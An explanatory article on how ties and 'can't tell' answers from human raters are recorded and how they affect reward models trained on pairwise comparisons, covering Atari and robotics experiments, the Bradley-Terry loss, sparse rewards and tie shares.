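# Ties and "can't tell" answers in training reward models from human comparisons

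## How does a reward model learn from comparisons, and what can a rater answer?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In a video game, the score can supply the reward. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule that produces the right rewards, even though people recognise the behaviour they want when they see it. A neural network called a reward model can supply the rewards instead. It learns to score behaviour from people who compare two samples at a time and say which is better.

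Sometimes a rater doesn't prefer either sample. If the two seem about equally good, the rater calls a tie. If the rater doesn't understand the samples or can't compare them, the rater answers "can't tell". How training treats these two answers changes what the reward model learns.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. In their best-known demonstration, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 answers, less than an hour of one person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand and judged the resulting backflip a lot less elegant.

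### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total score the reward model gives its behaviour. The second cuts short clips from the agent's recorded behaviour and sends them in pairs to a rater. The third fits the reward model to the answers collected so far and sends the updated scores back to the agent.

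For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected the first 500 comparisons from an agent with random settings, then collected new ones less often as training went on. They kept collecting them because the agent's behaviour changes, and a reward model trained only on early behaviour can give wrong rewards for later behaviour. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

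Each clip lasted one to two seconds (25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds, in the Atari experiments). Raters needed some time to understand what was happening even in very short clips, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Raters took three to five seconds per answer on average. They made 700 comparisons for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. These datasets are small for training a neural network, which is one reason every answer without a winner matters.

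Ties and "can't tell" answers can arise whether pairs are picked by model disagreement or at random, because either method can easily give a rater two clips with no reason to prefer one. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most, a method they called crude and found harmful in some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, built on the same design but drew clips at random, because picking by disagreement had brought no improvement.

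### From scores to a probability

The reward model gives a score to every step of a clip. Adding up the scores over the whole clip gives its total. Let d be the total for the first clip minus the total for the second. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this score difference into a probability:

P(first clip wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(-d))

The probability is one half when d is 0, rises to 0.88 at d = 2, and falls to 0.12 at d = -2. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

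The predicted preference depends only on d, the difference between the two clips' total scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every step would raise both totals equally, because the clips have the same length, and leave d unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot determine a zero point for the scores, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to an average of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the agent.

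The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They describe a task in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips of two steps each have the same total, -2, even if the agent makes only the best possible moves in one and only bad moves in the other. The formula then predicts that each clip is equally likely to be preferred, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would pick the one with the good moves. They propose replacing total reward with regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible.

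Their test used 1,812 answers from 50 people about a delivery game. The average prediction error (the loss explained below, where lower is better) was 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. Total reward therefore predicted human answers better than chance in this game, but not by a wide margin. For ties, this implies that two clips with equal true reward need not look equal to a person.

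### Fitting the scores to an answer

Training needs a number that measures how badly the reward model predicted the rater's answer. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. The system stores each answer as a target, a pair of weights (w1, w2) that add up to 1, and computes

loss = -w1 × ln P(first clip wins) - w2 × ln P(second clip wins)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A decisive label, meaning an answer that names a winner, puts all the weight on that winner. One of the two terms then vanishes, and the loss is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually chose.

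Suppose the first clip shows the agent shooting an enemy ship and the second shows it drifting. The half-trained reward model gives the first clip a total of 1.2 and the second a total of 0.4. The difference d is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the first clip wins is 0.69. If the rater picks the first clip, the target is (1, 0) and the loss is -ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks the second, the loss is -ln 0.31, or 1.17. In the first case, training raises the scores of the steps in the first clip and lowers those in the second. If d reached 2, the loss on this pair would drop to 0.13.

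A single answer doesn't show which of the 25 steps made the difference. The network has to learn this from many pairs, some with a ship being shot and some without.

Raters also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, one wrong click on an obvious pair can produce a very large loss, and training may distort the network's scores to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Ibarz and colleagues write this as replacing P in the loss with 0.9 × P + 0.05. At d = 6, the loss for a click on the wrong clip is about 6.0 under the plain formula and about 2.95 with the adjustment. The adjustment allows for mistakes but doesn't help raters who know they are unsure, so the interface has two further buttons for them.

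### The four answers and how they are stored

Christiano and colleagues gave their raters four possible answers, one on each arrow key.

| Rater's answer | Arrow key | Stored target | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left clip is better | Left | (1, 0) | Decisive |
| The right clip is better | Right | (0, 1) | Decisive |
| Tie | Up | (0.5, 0.5) | Half-half |
| "Can't tell" | Down | None | No record |

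Ibarz and colleagues used the same scheme, and so did Knox and colleagues. Raters in the Knox study could choose "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers but said one might try to extract information from them.

The Bradley-Terry model leaves no probability for a tie, because the two clips' chances of winning add up to 1 (some extensions add a third outcome). The loss can still process the half-half label, because it only requires two weights that add up to 1. In effect, the system records a tie as half a win for each clip, and the pair influences the scores like any other.

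A "can't tell" answer has no effect on the reward model because the database keeps no record of it. Anyone who inspects the stored comparisons later therefore can't see how often raters couldn't tell, or for which clips.

### What the raters were told

Under the 2017 instructions, contractors were to click "tie" if both clips "look about the same" to them, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was going on in a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For the Atari games, they were also asked to keep "can't tell" to a minimum "unless you truly are confused".

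Much of the rest of the guidance makes ties and "can't tell" answers rarer. Atari raters had to play the game for five minutes before judging any clips. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat its performance as average play. Several robotics tasks came with tie-breakers. For the hopping robot, raters were to look first at movement to the right, and if two clips were roughly level on that, to choose the one where the robot's centre was higher. The number of ties in a dataset therefore depends on the instructions as well as the clips.

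Because raters were asked to avoid "can't tell", a half-confused rater could well have clicked "tie" as the next most neutral button. That would give a half-half label to a pair that nobody had really judged. It's hard to know how often this happened, but confusion was probably a problem in at least one game, Qbert. The agent trained with human raters never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips may be confusing and difficult to evaluate.

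The pendulum task best shows the intended difference between a tie and "can't tell". The agent has to keep a pendulum pointing approximately upwards, and the instructions tell raters to expect plenty of both answers. If the pendulum has fallen in both clips, the pair is a tie because the rater can see that the results are equally bad. A tie doesn't indicate whether either clip is good. If the pendulum is off the side of the screen, the answer is "can't tell" because it might be upright or on the floor.

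In a mixed case, where one pendulum is visible and still up but the other is out of view, the instructions tell the rater to prefer the visible one. The rater can't know that the visible pendulum is doing better, so the label records a definite preference despite the missing information.

### A judgement about the clips, or a report about the rater

A tie is a judgement that the two items' scores should be close, and another rater with the same view of the clips could check it and disagree. "Can't tell" describes only the rater's inability to judge, so it is compatible with any score difference. For example, one of the hidden pendulums may be perfectly balanced and the other flat. Storing ties and dropping "can't tell" answers makes sense because only a tie contains a claim about what the scores should be.

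This distinction doesn't always hold. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, use the same four outcomes but call the last one "incomparable", and they point out that it can arise in two ways. The information may be incomplete, the question ambiguous or the rater somewhat irrational. Or the rater may fully understand both items but see a conflict between goals, such as when one self-driving car is faster and the other safer. In that second case, the refusal to choose is a fact about the items.

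Incomparability is also quite different from a tie. On their account, two items are equivalent when they match on every goal, and incomparable when each is far ahead of the other on something. A half-half label would not distinguish the two. As Drago and colleagues note, practical methods don't separate confused raters from conflicted ones, and discard both answers. The 2017 instructions prevent some of these conflicts by indicating which outcomes matter more. In the game BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships is "good" while getting shot is "very bad". But a clip can be "hard to evaluate" because the rater is either confused or conflicted, and the "can't tell" button covers both.

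### Raters that are programs

Many experiments on ties use a synthetic oracle instead of human raters. The oracle is a program that compares clips using the game's true score, which the agent never sees. It picks the clip that earned more reward and reports a tie when both earned the same. Christiano and colleagues used one for comparison with their human raters, and Ibarz and colleagues used one for most of their experiments so that they could run many simulations.

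The oracle can always compare two clips by their points, so it never needs to answer "can't tell". Its ties also differ from human ones. In the driving game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found that very similar clips could differ by a single point, so the oracle picked a winner where a person might well have seen no difference. Conversely, human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, whereas the oracle calls a tie if neither clip has earned any points yet. Evidence from synthetic ties therefore needs some care, because they come from an exact comparison of points, while a human tie is a rough impression of two short videos.

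### The same method for language models

Developers now use this method on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which a rater compares two responses to the same prompt and a reward model learns from the choices through the same Bradley-Terry loss. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores higher. The answers raters can give vary more than they did for the Atari clips. Some rating scales have a tie in the middle. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) used an eight-point scale without one, told raters to enter a tie as a slight preference for one side, and let them skip topics they didn't know.

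## What does a half-half label teach the model?

A half-half label trains the reward model to give both clips the same total score. This follows from the shape of the loss. With the target (0.5, 0.5), the loss on the pair is

tie loss = -0.5 × ln P - 0.5 × ln(1 - P)

where P is the predicted probability that the first clip wins. At P = 0.5 both logarithms equal ln 0.5, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Moving P in either direction makes one term smaller, but the other grows by more, so the loss goes up. P is 0.5 only when the score difference d is 0, so equal totals give the lowest loss.

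Training moves the scores according to the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as d rises. If the label names the first clip as the winner, the slope is P - 1. That is always negative, so training raises d. If the label names the second clip, the slope is P, which is always positive, so training lowers d. A half-half label takes half of each:

slope = 0.5 × (P - 1) + 0.5 × P = P - 0.5

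With a half-half label, the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference (first clip minus second) is positive when the first clip has the higher total score, negative when the second does, and zero when they are equal. Training on a tie therefore shrinks any score difference the model currently gives the pair.

Researchers used the same label long before anyone trained reward models on Atari clips. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), Burges, Shaked and colleagues introduced RankNet, a neural network that ranks search results, and trained it on pairs with this loss. They noted that a target of one half makes the loss symmetric, with its minimum where the two scores are equal, and recommended it for items that should have the same rank. They also described one half as the target when there is no information about which item ranks higher. The loss is identical in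 the two cases, so a pair that someone judged equal and a pair that nobody could judge would both pull the scores together. It therefore matters that Christiano and colleagues kept "can't tell" answers out of their database.

### Equal totals

If the first clip won, score differences of d = 2, d = 5 and d = 50 all predict the right answer, and the loss keeps falling as d grows. For a tie, the loss is lowest at d = 0. A tie therefore constrains the size of the score difference more tightly than a win does, but it doesn't favor either clip.

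The equal-score condition applies only to the clips' totals. A clip in which the agent gains a point and then loses one can have the same total as a clip in which nothing happens, even though their step scores are quite different. Two clips in which nothing happens can also tie with totals of 7 each rather than zero, because comparisons never fix a zero point.

A more direct way to get equal totals is to penalise the squared difference between them, d². Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for simulated robotics tasks in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*. In one of their examples, two agents fail to steer a ball to the middle of a maze. The true reward for each is zero, but the learned reward model gives them different scores. The researchers added d², multiplied by a small weight (usually 0.05), to the loss for every tied pair.

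Near d = 0, the squared penalty is almost the same as a half-half label, whose tie loss is close to 0.693 + d²/8 there. When the model is badly wrong, the slope of the squared penalty keeps growing with d, while the slope of the tie loss never exceeds 0.5. Burges and colleagues thought a cost that becomes a straight line far from its minimum was likely to be more robust to noisy labels than a quadratic one. If a rater pressed "tie" by accident on an obvious pair, the half-half label would do less damage. The robotics experiments don't settle which is better, because their baselines learned mainly from decisive labels. Their gains are evidence for using ties, and only indirectly for squaring the difference.

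### Gold and blue rooms

Suppose the reward model uses only two features. It adds a gold weight to a clip's total if the agent collects gold, and a room weight if the clip takes place in a blue room. In the training data, the agent has only ever found gold in blue rooms. Every winning clip has both features and every losing clip has neither, so for each decisive label

d = gold weight + room weight

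The decisive labels can only teach the model about the sum of the two weights. Weights of (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give d = 4 and a loss of 0.018, although with (0, 4) gold adds nothing to the score. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. If both weights start at zero, training raises them at the same rate, so they end up equal. A penalty on squared weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, also favours equal weights, since 2² + 2² = 8 and 4² + 0² = 16. An agent trained on the resulting scores could collect half the available reward by standing in a blue room.

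Now a rater compares two clips, one in a blue room and one elsewhere, and calls a tie. Neither clip contains gold, so d equals the room weight. At a room weight of 2, the tie loss is 1.127 and its slope is 0.381, so training lowers the room weight.

The decisive labels only slightly slow the fall in the room weight. At a sum of 4 their slope is only -0.018, so with one tie and one decisive label in the batch, the combined slope is 0.363 on the room weight and -0.018 on the gold weight. The room weight therefore falls about twenty times as fast as the gold weight rises. As the sum drops, the decisive labels push both weights up more strongly, but the tie opposes only a rise in the room weight. The gold weight can therefore make up the whole drop in the sum, while the room weight moves towards zero. A penalty on squared weights would keep the room weight slightly above zero.

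*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives the same behaviour for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It shows that in a model that adds up weighted features, a tie changes only the weights of features on which the two responses differ. If the model already gives both responses equal scores, the tie changes nothing. Ties could therefore help keep a model from rewarding features that correlate with winning but don't make a response better, and some researchers now add ties on purpose.

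The tie in the example was useful because it separated gold from room color, which had always appeared together in the decisive labels. Two clips without gold, both in blue rooms, would have d = 0 whatever the weights were, so the model would fit that tie perfectly from the start and learn nothing from it. The tied clips don't have to be failures. Two clips with gold, one in a blue room and one in a red room, would have exactly the same effect on the room weight.

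### Chains of ties

If clip A ties with clip B, and B ties with C, the scores that best fit both labels also make A and C equal. Burges and colleagues show that, for their pairwise probabilities, two targets of one half imply a third. Ties therefore sort clips into groups with equal scores, and decisive labels order the groups. If ten clips are linked by ties and a rater prefers a gold clip to one of them, that label is a reason to score the gold clip above all ten.

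Human ties are not always transitive, because "about the same" covers small differences, and small differences add up. Given eleven clips, each slightly better than the last, a rater might call every neighbouring pair a tie and still easily see that the eleventh is better than the first. Taken literally, the ten ties imply that the first and eleventh clips are equally good, which contradicts the rater's clear preference for the eleventh.

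The model can fit these conflicting labels fairly well because the tie loss is nearly flat around d = 0. If the eleven scores are free to move and each label counts once, the best fit puts neighbouring clips about 0.27 apart. The first and last clips are then about 2.65 apart, so the model predicts the decisive label with a probability of 93%. The loss on each tie is less than 0.01 above its minimum. With many more ties than decisive labels, though, the first and last scores would move closer together.

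### A data set of nothing but ties

A model that gives every clip the same score fits any set of half-half labels perfectly, though it has learned nothing about what is good. Every d is 0, so every tie has its lowest possible loss and the slope is zero everywhere. Even if the scores vary, half-half labels can't determine which end of the ranking is better, because replacing every score s with -s reverses the ranking and leaves the loss on each tie unchanged.

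Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, tried this with two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each as a reward model on 32,768 pairs of responses and varied the proportion of ties. When all the training pairs were ties, both models had a loss of 0.6931 on held-out pairs, the same as a model that gives every response the same score. The Llama model put 34% of the held-out pairs in the right order and the Gemma model 48%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

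When trained with no ties, the Gemma model put 93.6% of held-out pairs in the right order, but its loss was 6.48, far worse than that of the constant model. A loss that high requires enormous score differences, which make the model almost certain about pairs on which the reference labels leave real doubt. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.60, while accuracy rose only to 94.7%. The Llama model's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33, with a similarly small change in accuracy. In these runs, the half-half labels affected how far apart the scores were much more than they affected their order. That makes sense, because decisive labels can keep pushing scores apart without limit unless ties pull them back together.

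*Multi-Type Preference Learning* reports a result that seems to go against the argument that ties alone are useless. On two simulated tasks, learning only from ties helped, though less than learning from decisive labels. It's hard to see how ties could have taught an agent which way to swing a pendulum, so the improvement may have come from another part of the training, such as the agent's own exploration.

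Real data sets mix ties with decisive labels, and a few decisive labels can be enough to rank large groups of tied clips against each other. Christiano and colleagues wrote in a footnote that ties still provide significant information to the reward model "as long as they are not too common", but they didn't give a threshold. The gold example suggests that the threshold depends on which clips are tied, not only on how many.

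### Three ways to record the same tie

Some training software requires a winner for every comparison. Two common ways to record a tie in such software are to enter the pair twice, once with each clip as the winner, and to choose the winner by flipping a fair coin.

| Record of the tie | Loss on the pair | Slope at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-half label | -0.5 ln P - 0.5 ln(1 - P) | 0.381 |
| Both orders, entered once each | -ln P - ln(1 - P) | 0.762 |
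| Fair coin flip | -ln P or -ln(1 - P), equally likely | -0.119 or 0.881, average 0.381 |

Recording a tie twice, once with each response as the winner, gives exactly twice the loss of a half-half label. The loss is still lowest when the two scores are equal, but the tie counts double. Giving each copy half the usual weight corrects this. Without that correction, if half the pairs in a data set are ties, two thirds of the entries come from ties.

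Labelling a pair 0 or 1 by coin flip gives the same loss, on average, as always labelling it 0.5. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove this more generally. Cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so any two labelling methods with the same average label for each pair have the same expected loss, whatever model is being trained.

Moya and colleagues report some experimental support for the equivalence. They analyse ties by averaging the loss over both orders, but when they train, they pick one order at random for each tie. In a small linear model, they added ties one at a time, each in a randomly chosen order, and grouped the results by the size of the score difference. In each of the ten groups, the average effect matched the prediction from the two-order loss within the margin of error.

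A single coin flip is much noisier than a half-half label, because its slope is always 0.5 above or below the half-half slope. Even when the two totals are already equal, a coin flip pushes them apart, whereas a half-half label doesn't change them.

If there are ten ties of the blue-room kind and nothing else affects the room weight, the coin flips will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. A 7 to 3 split gives a best-fitting room weight of 0.85 or −0.85, when it should be zero. With a hundred ties, an ordinary 55 to 45 split gives a weight of 0.20 in either direction. A large network can also memorise individual flips, which lowers its training loss but makes its scores worse. Flipping a new coin each time training returns to a pair would reduce the problem because the flips would average out.

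Liu, Pan and colleagues also prove that labels with a tie option are never worse than winner-only labels on one standard measure of overfitting, which reflects how easily a family of models can fit random noise. The proof doesn't show how large the effect is, but their experiments give an indication. They used a large existing reward model to estimate the probability that each response was better, then drew labels at random from that probability. If the first response had a probability of 0.8, it won 80% of the time in the winner-only version, while in the version with ties it won 60% of the time and tied 40%. Counting a tie as half a win, both versions average 0.8.

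On new pairs from the same source, the two versions scored within about 0.3 percentage points of each other. On RewardBench, a separate test set for reward models, the version with ties scored about 3.5 points higher with both language models (80.2% against 76.7% for Llama, and 85.8% against 82.4% for Gemma). These labels had the right average by construction, but real raters may press "tie" for pairs on which people would split 60 to 40 if they had to choose. The half-half label then pulls together two scores that should be about 0.4 apart.

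If the software records every tie as a win for the first clip, the effect depends on how the clips are ordered. Random ordering makes the rule equivalent to a coin flip, but if the blue-room clip always comes first, each tie becomes a decisive label in favour of blue rooms. The slope on the room weight is then P - 1, which never reaches zero, so training raises the weight that the ties should have lowered. A programmer can introduce this error by accident, for example by letting the first clip win whenever its score is greater than or equal to the second's.

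### Why a high loss can be a perfect fit

The average loss over a whole data set is hard to interpret without knowing how many ties are in it. A perfect model can bring the loss on a decisive label close to zero, but the loss on a half-half label can't go below 0.693. If t is the tie share, the fraction of compared pairs labelled as ties, then

lowest possible average loss = t × 0.693

Ibarz and colleagues plotted this floor next to the actual loss for each of their nine Atari games. The floor varied a lot between games and was high in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where ties were common. It also changed during training as new labels came in. If the tie share grows from 30% to 60%, the floor doubles from 0.208 to 0.416, and the loss may rise even as the model improves.

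A model that gives every clip the same score has a loss of 0.693 on every pair, tied or not. If 90% of pairs are ties, the lowest possible average loss is 0.624, only 0.069 lower. Someone watching the raw loss would see an almost flat line near 0.693 and could easily conclude that training had failed.

The gap between the loss and its floor is therefore more informative than the loss alone. A loss of 0.45 at a tie share of 60% is only 0.03 above its floor. A loss of 0.25 at a tie share of 5% looks better, but it is a considerably worse fit because it is 0.22 above its floor of 0.035.

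In the Atari experiments, the loss stayed fairly close to the floor in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Hero, Qbert and Seaquest it was 50% to 100% above the floor. Enduro had the highest ratio, at more than four times the floor, yet the agent learned to play it well. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the gap to pairs that the oracle decided by a single point. The reward model often failed to predict those winners, but it learned about the important events, such as crashes. The ratio also exaggerates the problem in games with few ties, because the floor is so small.

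### The allowance for random answers

The 10% allowance for random answers also changes the effect of ties. It replaces P in the loss with 0.9 × P + 0.05, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Christiano and colleagues added the allowance because people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one clip is obviously better.

| Score difference d | Plain tie loss | Plain slope | Adjusted tie loss | Adjusted slope |
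|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.231 | 0.788 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 1.127 | 0.381 | 1.010 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 2.018 | 0.482 | 1.392 | 0.112 |
| 6 | 3.002 | 0.498 | 1.503 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 4.000 | 0.500 | 1.521 | 0.003 |

Under both formulas, the loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 0.693. As the totals move apart, the loss keeps rising under the plain formula, with a slope that approaches 0.5, but levels off near 1.52 under the adjusted formula, with a slope that approaches zero. The adjusted formula's correction is strongest around d = 2. At d = 6, it is weaker than at d = 1 and about a twenty-fifth of the correction under the plain formula.

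A tie therefore works well against a moderately wrong score difference but does very little to correct a badly wrong one. If the room weight had already reached 6 before the first blue-room tie arrived, that tie would barely change it. This is sensible if the tie was a slip, since a very large predicted difference is some reason to disregard a single contrary label. It is less sensible if the tie came from a synthetic oracle, whose ties are never slips, or from a person who looked carefully and saw no difference. Ibarz and colleagues also penalized the squares of the predicted rewards, which pulls large scores down regardless of the labels, so very large differences on tied pairs may have been rare in their experiments.

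The adjustment also raises the lowest possible loss on a decisive label from zero to -ln 0.95, or 0.051. This matters little when ties are common, but at a tie share of 5% it raises the lowest possible average loss from 0.035 to 0.083. If the loss that Ibarz and colleagues plotted includes the adjustment, part of the gap in a game like Enduro comes from this higher minimum rather than from bad predictions.

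## Why do games with rare rewards produce so many ties?

In many games, most short clips of play earn no points. A synthetic oracle compares clips by their points, so it reports a tie when neither clip earns any. Christiano and colleagues write in the footnote on ties that this happens fairly often in Atari games with sparse rewards. They add that such ties never made up a large majority of their data, because they compared clips rather than single moments, and that ties are still informative if they are not too common.

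Ibarz and colleagues seem more concerned about this, writing that sparse rewards make learning from comparisons harder because they produce "fewer informative preference labels". Their examples are Private Eye, a detective game, and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and jewels from chambers full of traps.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of games. Neither game was in the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues added both, along with Hero, because all three are hard to explore. The footnote's reassurance therefore applies to games where points are much more frequent.

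The two remarks are also compatible, because a pair of empty clips can teach the reward model some things but not others. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020), the first room of Montezuma's Revenge has only two rewards, 100 points for taking the key and 300 for leaving the room. Suppose one clip shows the agent climbing down a ladder and the other shows it standing on a ledge. The oracle reports a tie because neither clip earns points. If the reward model had scored ladders above ledges, training shrinks that difference, which is correct in terms of points. But the key appears in neither clip, so the tie doesn't teach the model to score the key above anything else.

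The model still needs a decisive label to learn what earns points. If the agent then climbs a ladder and takes the key in a winning clip, the earlier tie is a reason to credit the key rather than the climb, just as the blue-room tie was a reason to credit the gold.

### Calculating the tie share

Let p be the probability that a step earns a reward, and n the number of steps in a clip. If steps are independent of each other and the system pairs clips at random, then

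P(one clip is empty) = (1 - p)^n

P(both clips are empty) = (1 - p)^(2n)

If one step in a hundred has a reward, a 25-step clip is empty 78% of the time, and both clips are empty in about 60% of pairs. If the oracle compared single steps instead, both would be empty in 98% of pairs. This supports the footnote's explanation that using clips kept the ties down. But clips help less when rewards are rarer. If one step in a thousand has a reward, both 25-step clips are empty in about 95% of pairs.

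*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured how often a step gave trained agents a non-zero reward in three of the games from the 2017 experiments. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula to those rates, assuming the paper's steps are as long as those in the clips.

| Game | Steps with a reward | 25-step clips that are empty | Pairs with both clips empty |
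|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.36% | 71% | 50% |
| Space Invaders | 3.59% | 40% | 16% |
| Breakout | 4.37% | 33% | 11% |

The study describes all three as sparse-reward tasks, but empty clips would not lead to ties in a large majority of comparisons in any of them. This fits what Christiano and colleagues reported.

Two clips also tie when they earn the same non-zero score. If every reward is worth one point and p is 0.01, these ties raise the share of tied pairs from 60% to 64%. Christiano and colleagues limited each Atari reward to between -1 and 1. If their oracle compared these limited rewards, a clip with one large prize would also have tied with a clip with one small prize.

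The independence assumption is rough, and it can make the estimated share of empty pairs too high or too low. Pong points can't come in quick succession, because each one takes a rally. If points were evenly spaced at the measured rate of about one every 73 steps, both clips would be empty in 43% of pairs rather than 50%. Bursts of reward have the opposite effect. If rewards always came on five steps in a row, with the same overall rate of one step in a hundred, both clips would be empty in about 89% of pairs instead of 60%.

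The formula is also a looser guide to the 2017 data, because Christiano and colleagues mostly didn't pair clips at random.

### How common is too common?

Information theory offers a way to put a number on "too common". It measures how much an answer reveals in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If each clip is equally likely to win, an answer carries at most

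h(t) + (1 - t) bits

where t is the tie share and h(t) = -t × log2(t) - (1 - t) × log2(1 - t). The first term is the information about whether there is a winner at all. The second is the one further bit about which clip won, which only arises in the share of pairs that have a winner.

The table applies this to Ibarz and colleagues' set-up, which had 6,800 labels in total and training batches of 16 pairs. The figures come from the formula, not from an experiment.

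| Tie share | Most bits per answer | Decisive labels out of 6,800 | Decisive labels in an average batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 6,800 | 16 |
| 33% | 1.58 | 4,533 | 10.7 |
| 60% | 1.37 | 2,720 | 6.4 |
| 77% | 1.01 | 1,564 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 0.34 | 340 | 0.8 |
| 98% | 0.16 | 136 | 0.3 |

A moderate number of ties increases the information in each answer, because ties add a third possible answer. An answer carries the most information when all three are equally likely. Even when 77% of answers are ties, each can carry as much information as it would if ties never happened, but above that share the amount falls quickly. By this measure, a game has too many ties if it gives a reward on one step in a thousand, but not if it gives a reward on one step in a hundred.

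When 95% of labels are ties, 44% of batches contain no decisive label, so training on those batches can only pull scores together. The reward model also doesn't train on all 340 decisive labels, because Ibarz and colleagues set aside 1/e of the data (about 37%) to check for overfitting. That would leave around 215 decisive labels for training.

They also complain that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Their estimates of human effort assume 750 labels an hour. At that speed, comparisons can yield at most about 250 bits an hour if 95% are ties, and about 1,000 if 60% are.

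These are upper limits, and real training probably gets much less. The formula assumes that each answer is unpredictable, but a reward model that already gives both clips the same score learns nothing from a tie between them. The Bradley-Terry model also has no outcome for a tie, so the loss can't make full use of knowing that a comparison ended in a tie rather than a win. And a bit of information about which events earn nothing may help the agent less than a bit about which events earn points. So 77% is better read as the point where ties are clearly a problem than as a safe level.

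### Clip length

Lengthening the clips is the most direct way to reduce ties, but it takes more of the rater's time. The next table is based on an assumed reward of one point on one step in a hundred. Its ties include pairs where both clips score zero and pairs where both have the same non-zero score.

| Steps per clip | Tie share | Decisive labels per 100 pairs | Decisive labels per 10,000 steps watched |
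|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2 | 99 |
| 5 | 91% | 9 | 93 |
| 25 | 64% | 36 | 71 |
| 50 | 47% | 53 | 53 |
| 100 | 31% | 69 | 35 |

Longer clips produce more decisive labels per pair but fewer per step of footage. Christiano and colleagues found the same pattern in how well their agents learned, with longer clips helping significantly more per clip but significantly less per frame. Matching those results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons.

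But ties can't be the whole explanation for their finding. They tested single frames only on the simulated robotics tasks, where the reward depends on distances, positions and speeds, so two clips rarely earn exactly the same amount. Clip length also mattered in the simulated robot tests of *LEMUR* (2026), a method for training one agent on the conflicting preferences of several raters. It mattered more than the method of choosing which pairs to show. Longer clips evidently have other advantages. Christiano and colleagues mention that in Atari the extra context often made clips easier to compare. In a game with sparse rewards, having fewer ties would be a further advantage.

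In very sparse games, clips would have to be impractically long. At one reward per thousand steps, clips need to be about 250 steps, or 17 seconds, to bring the share of empty pairs down to 60%. A rater would have to watch ten times as much footage for each answer. The decisive labels would also be harder to learn from, because any of 250 steps could be why a clip won.

### How well the agent already plays

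The reward rate in the formula depends on the agent as well as the game. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) formally defines sparse reward without reference to the agent. The definition uses reward density, the fraction of all possible moves between a task's states that earn more than the usual reward, which is typically zero. A task has sparse rewards if its reward density is above zero but far below one, with no exact threshold. This definition is useful for comparing tasks, but the tie share depends on how often the agent makes the rewarded moves, so two agents in the same game can produce very different numbers of ties.

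Ties are usually most common at the beginning of training. To reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, point out that the probabilities of these stages multiply. If each stage had a one in ten chance of success, the agent would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. They report that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

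At that rate, only about one pair in 10,000 would contain a reward. The 6,800 pairs that Ibarz and colleagues used show at most 340,000 steps of play. If a random agent had supplied all of them, the whole data set would be expected to contain 0.7 rewards. That number would be closer to three if Salimans and Chen were counting single video frames, since each agent step covers four frames. Longer clips wouldn't solve the problem, because each would have to last more than two hours to bring the share of pairs without a reward down to 60%.

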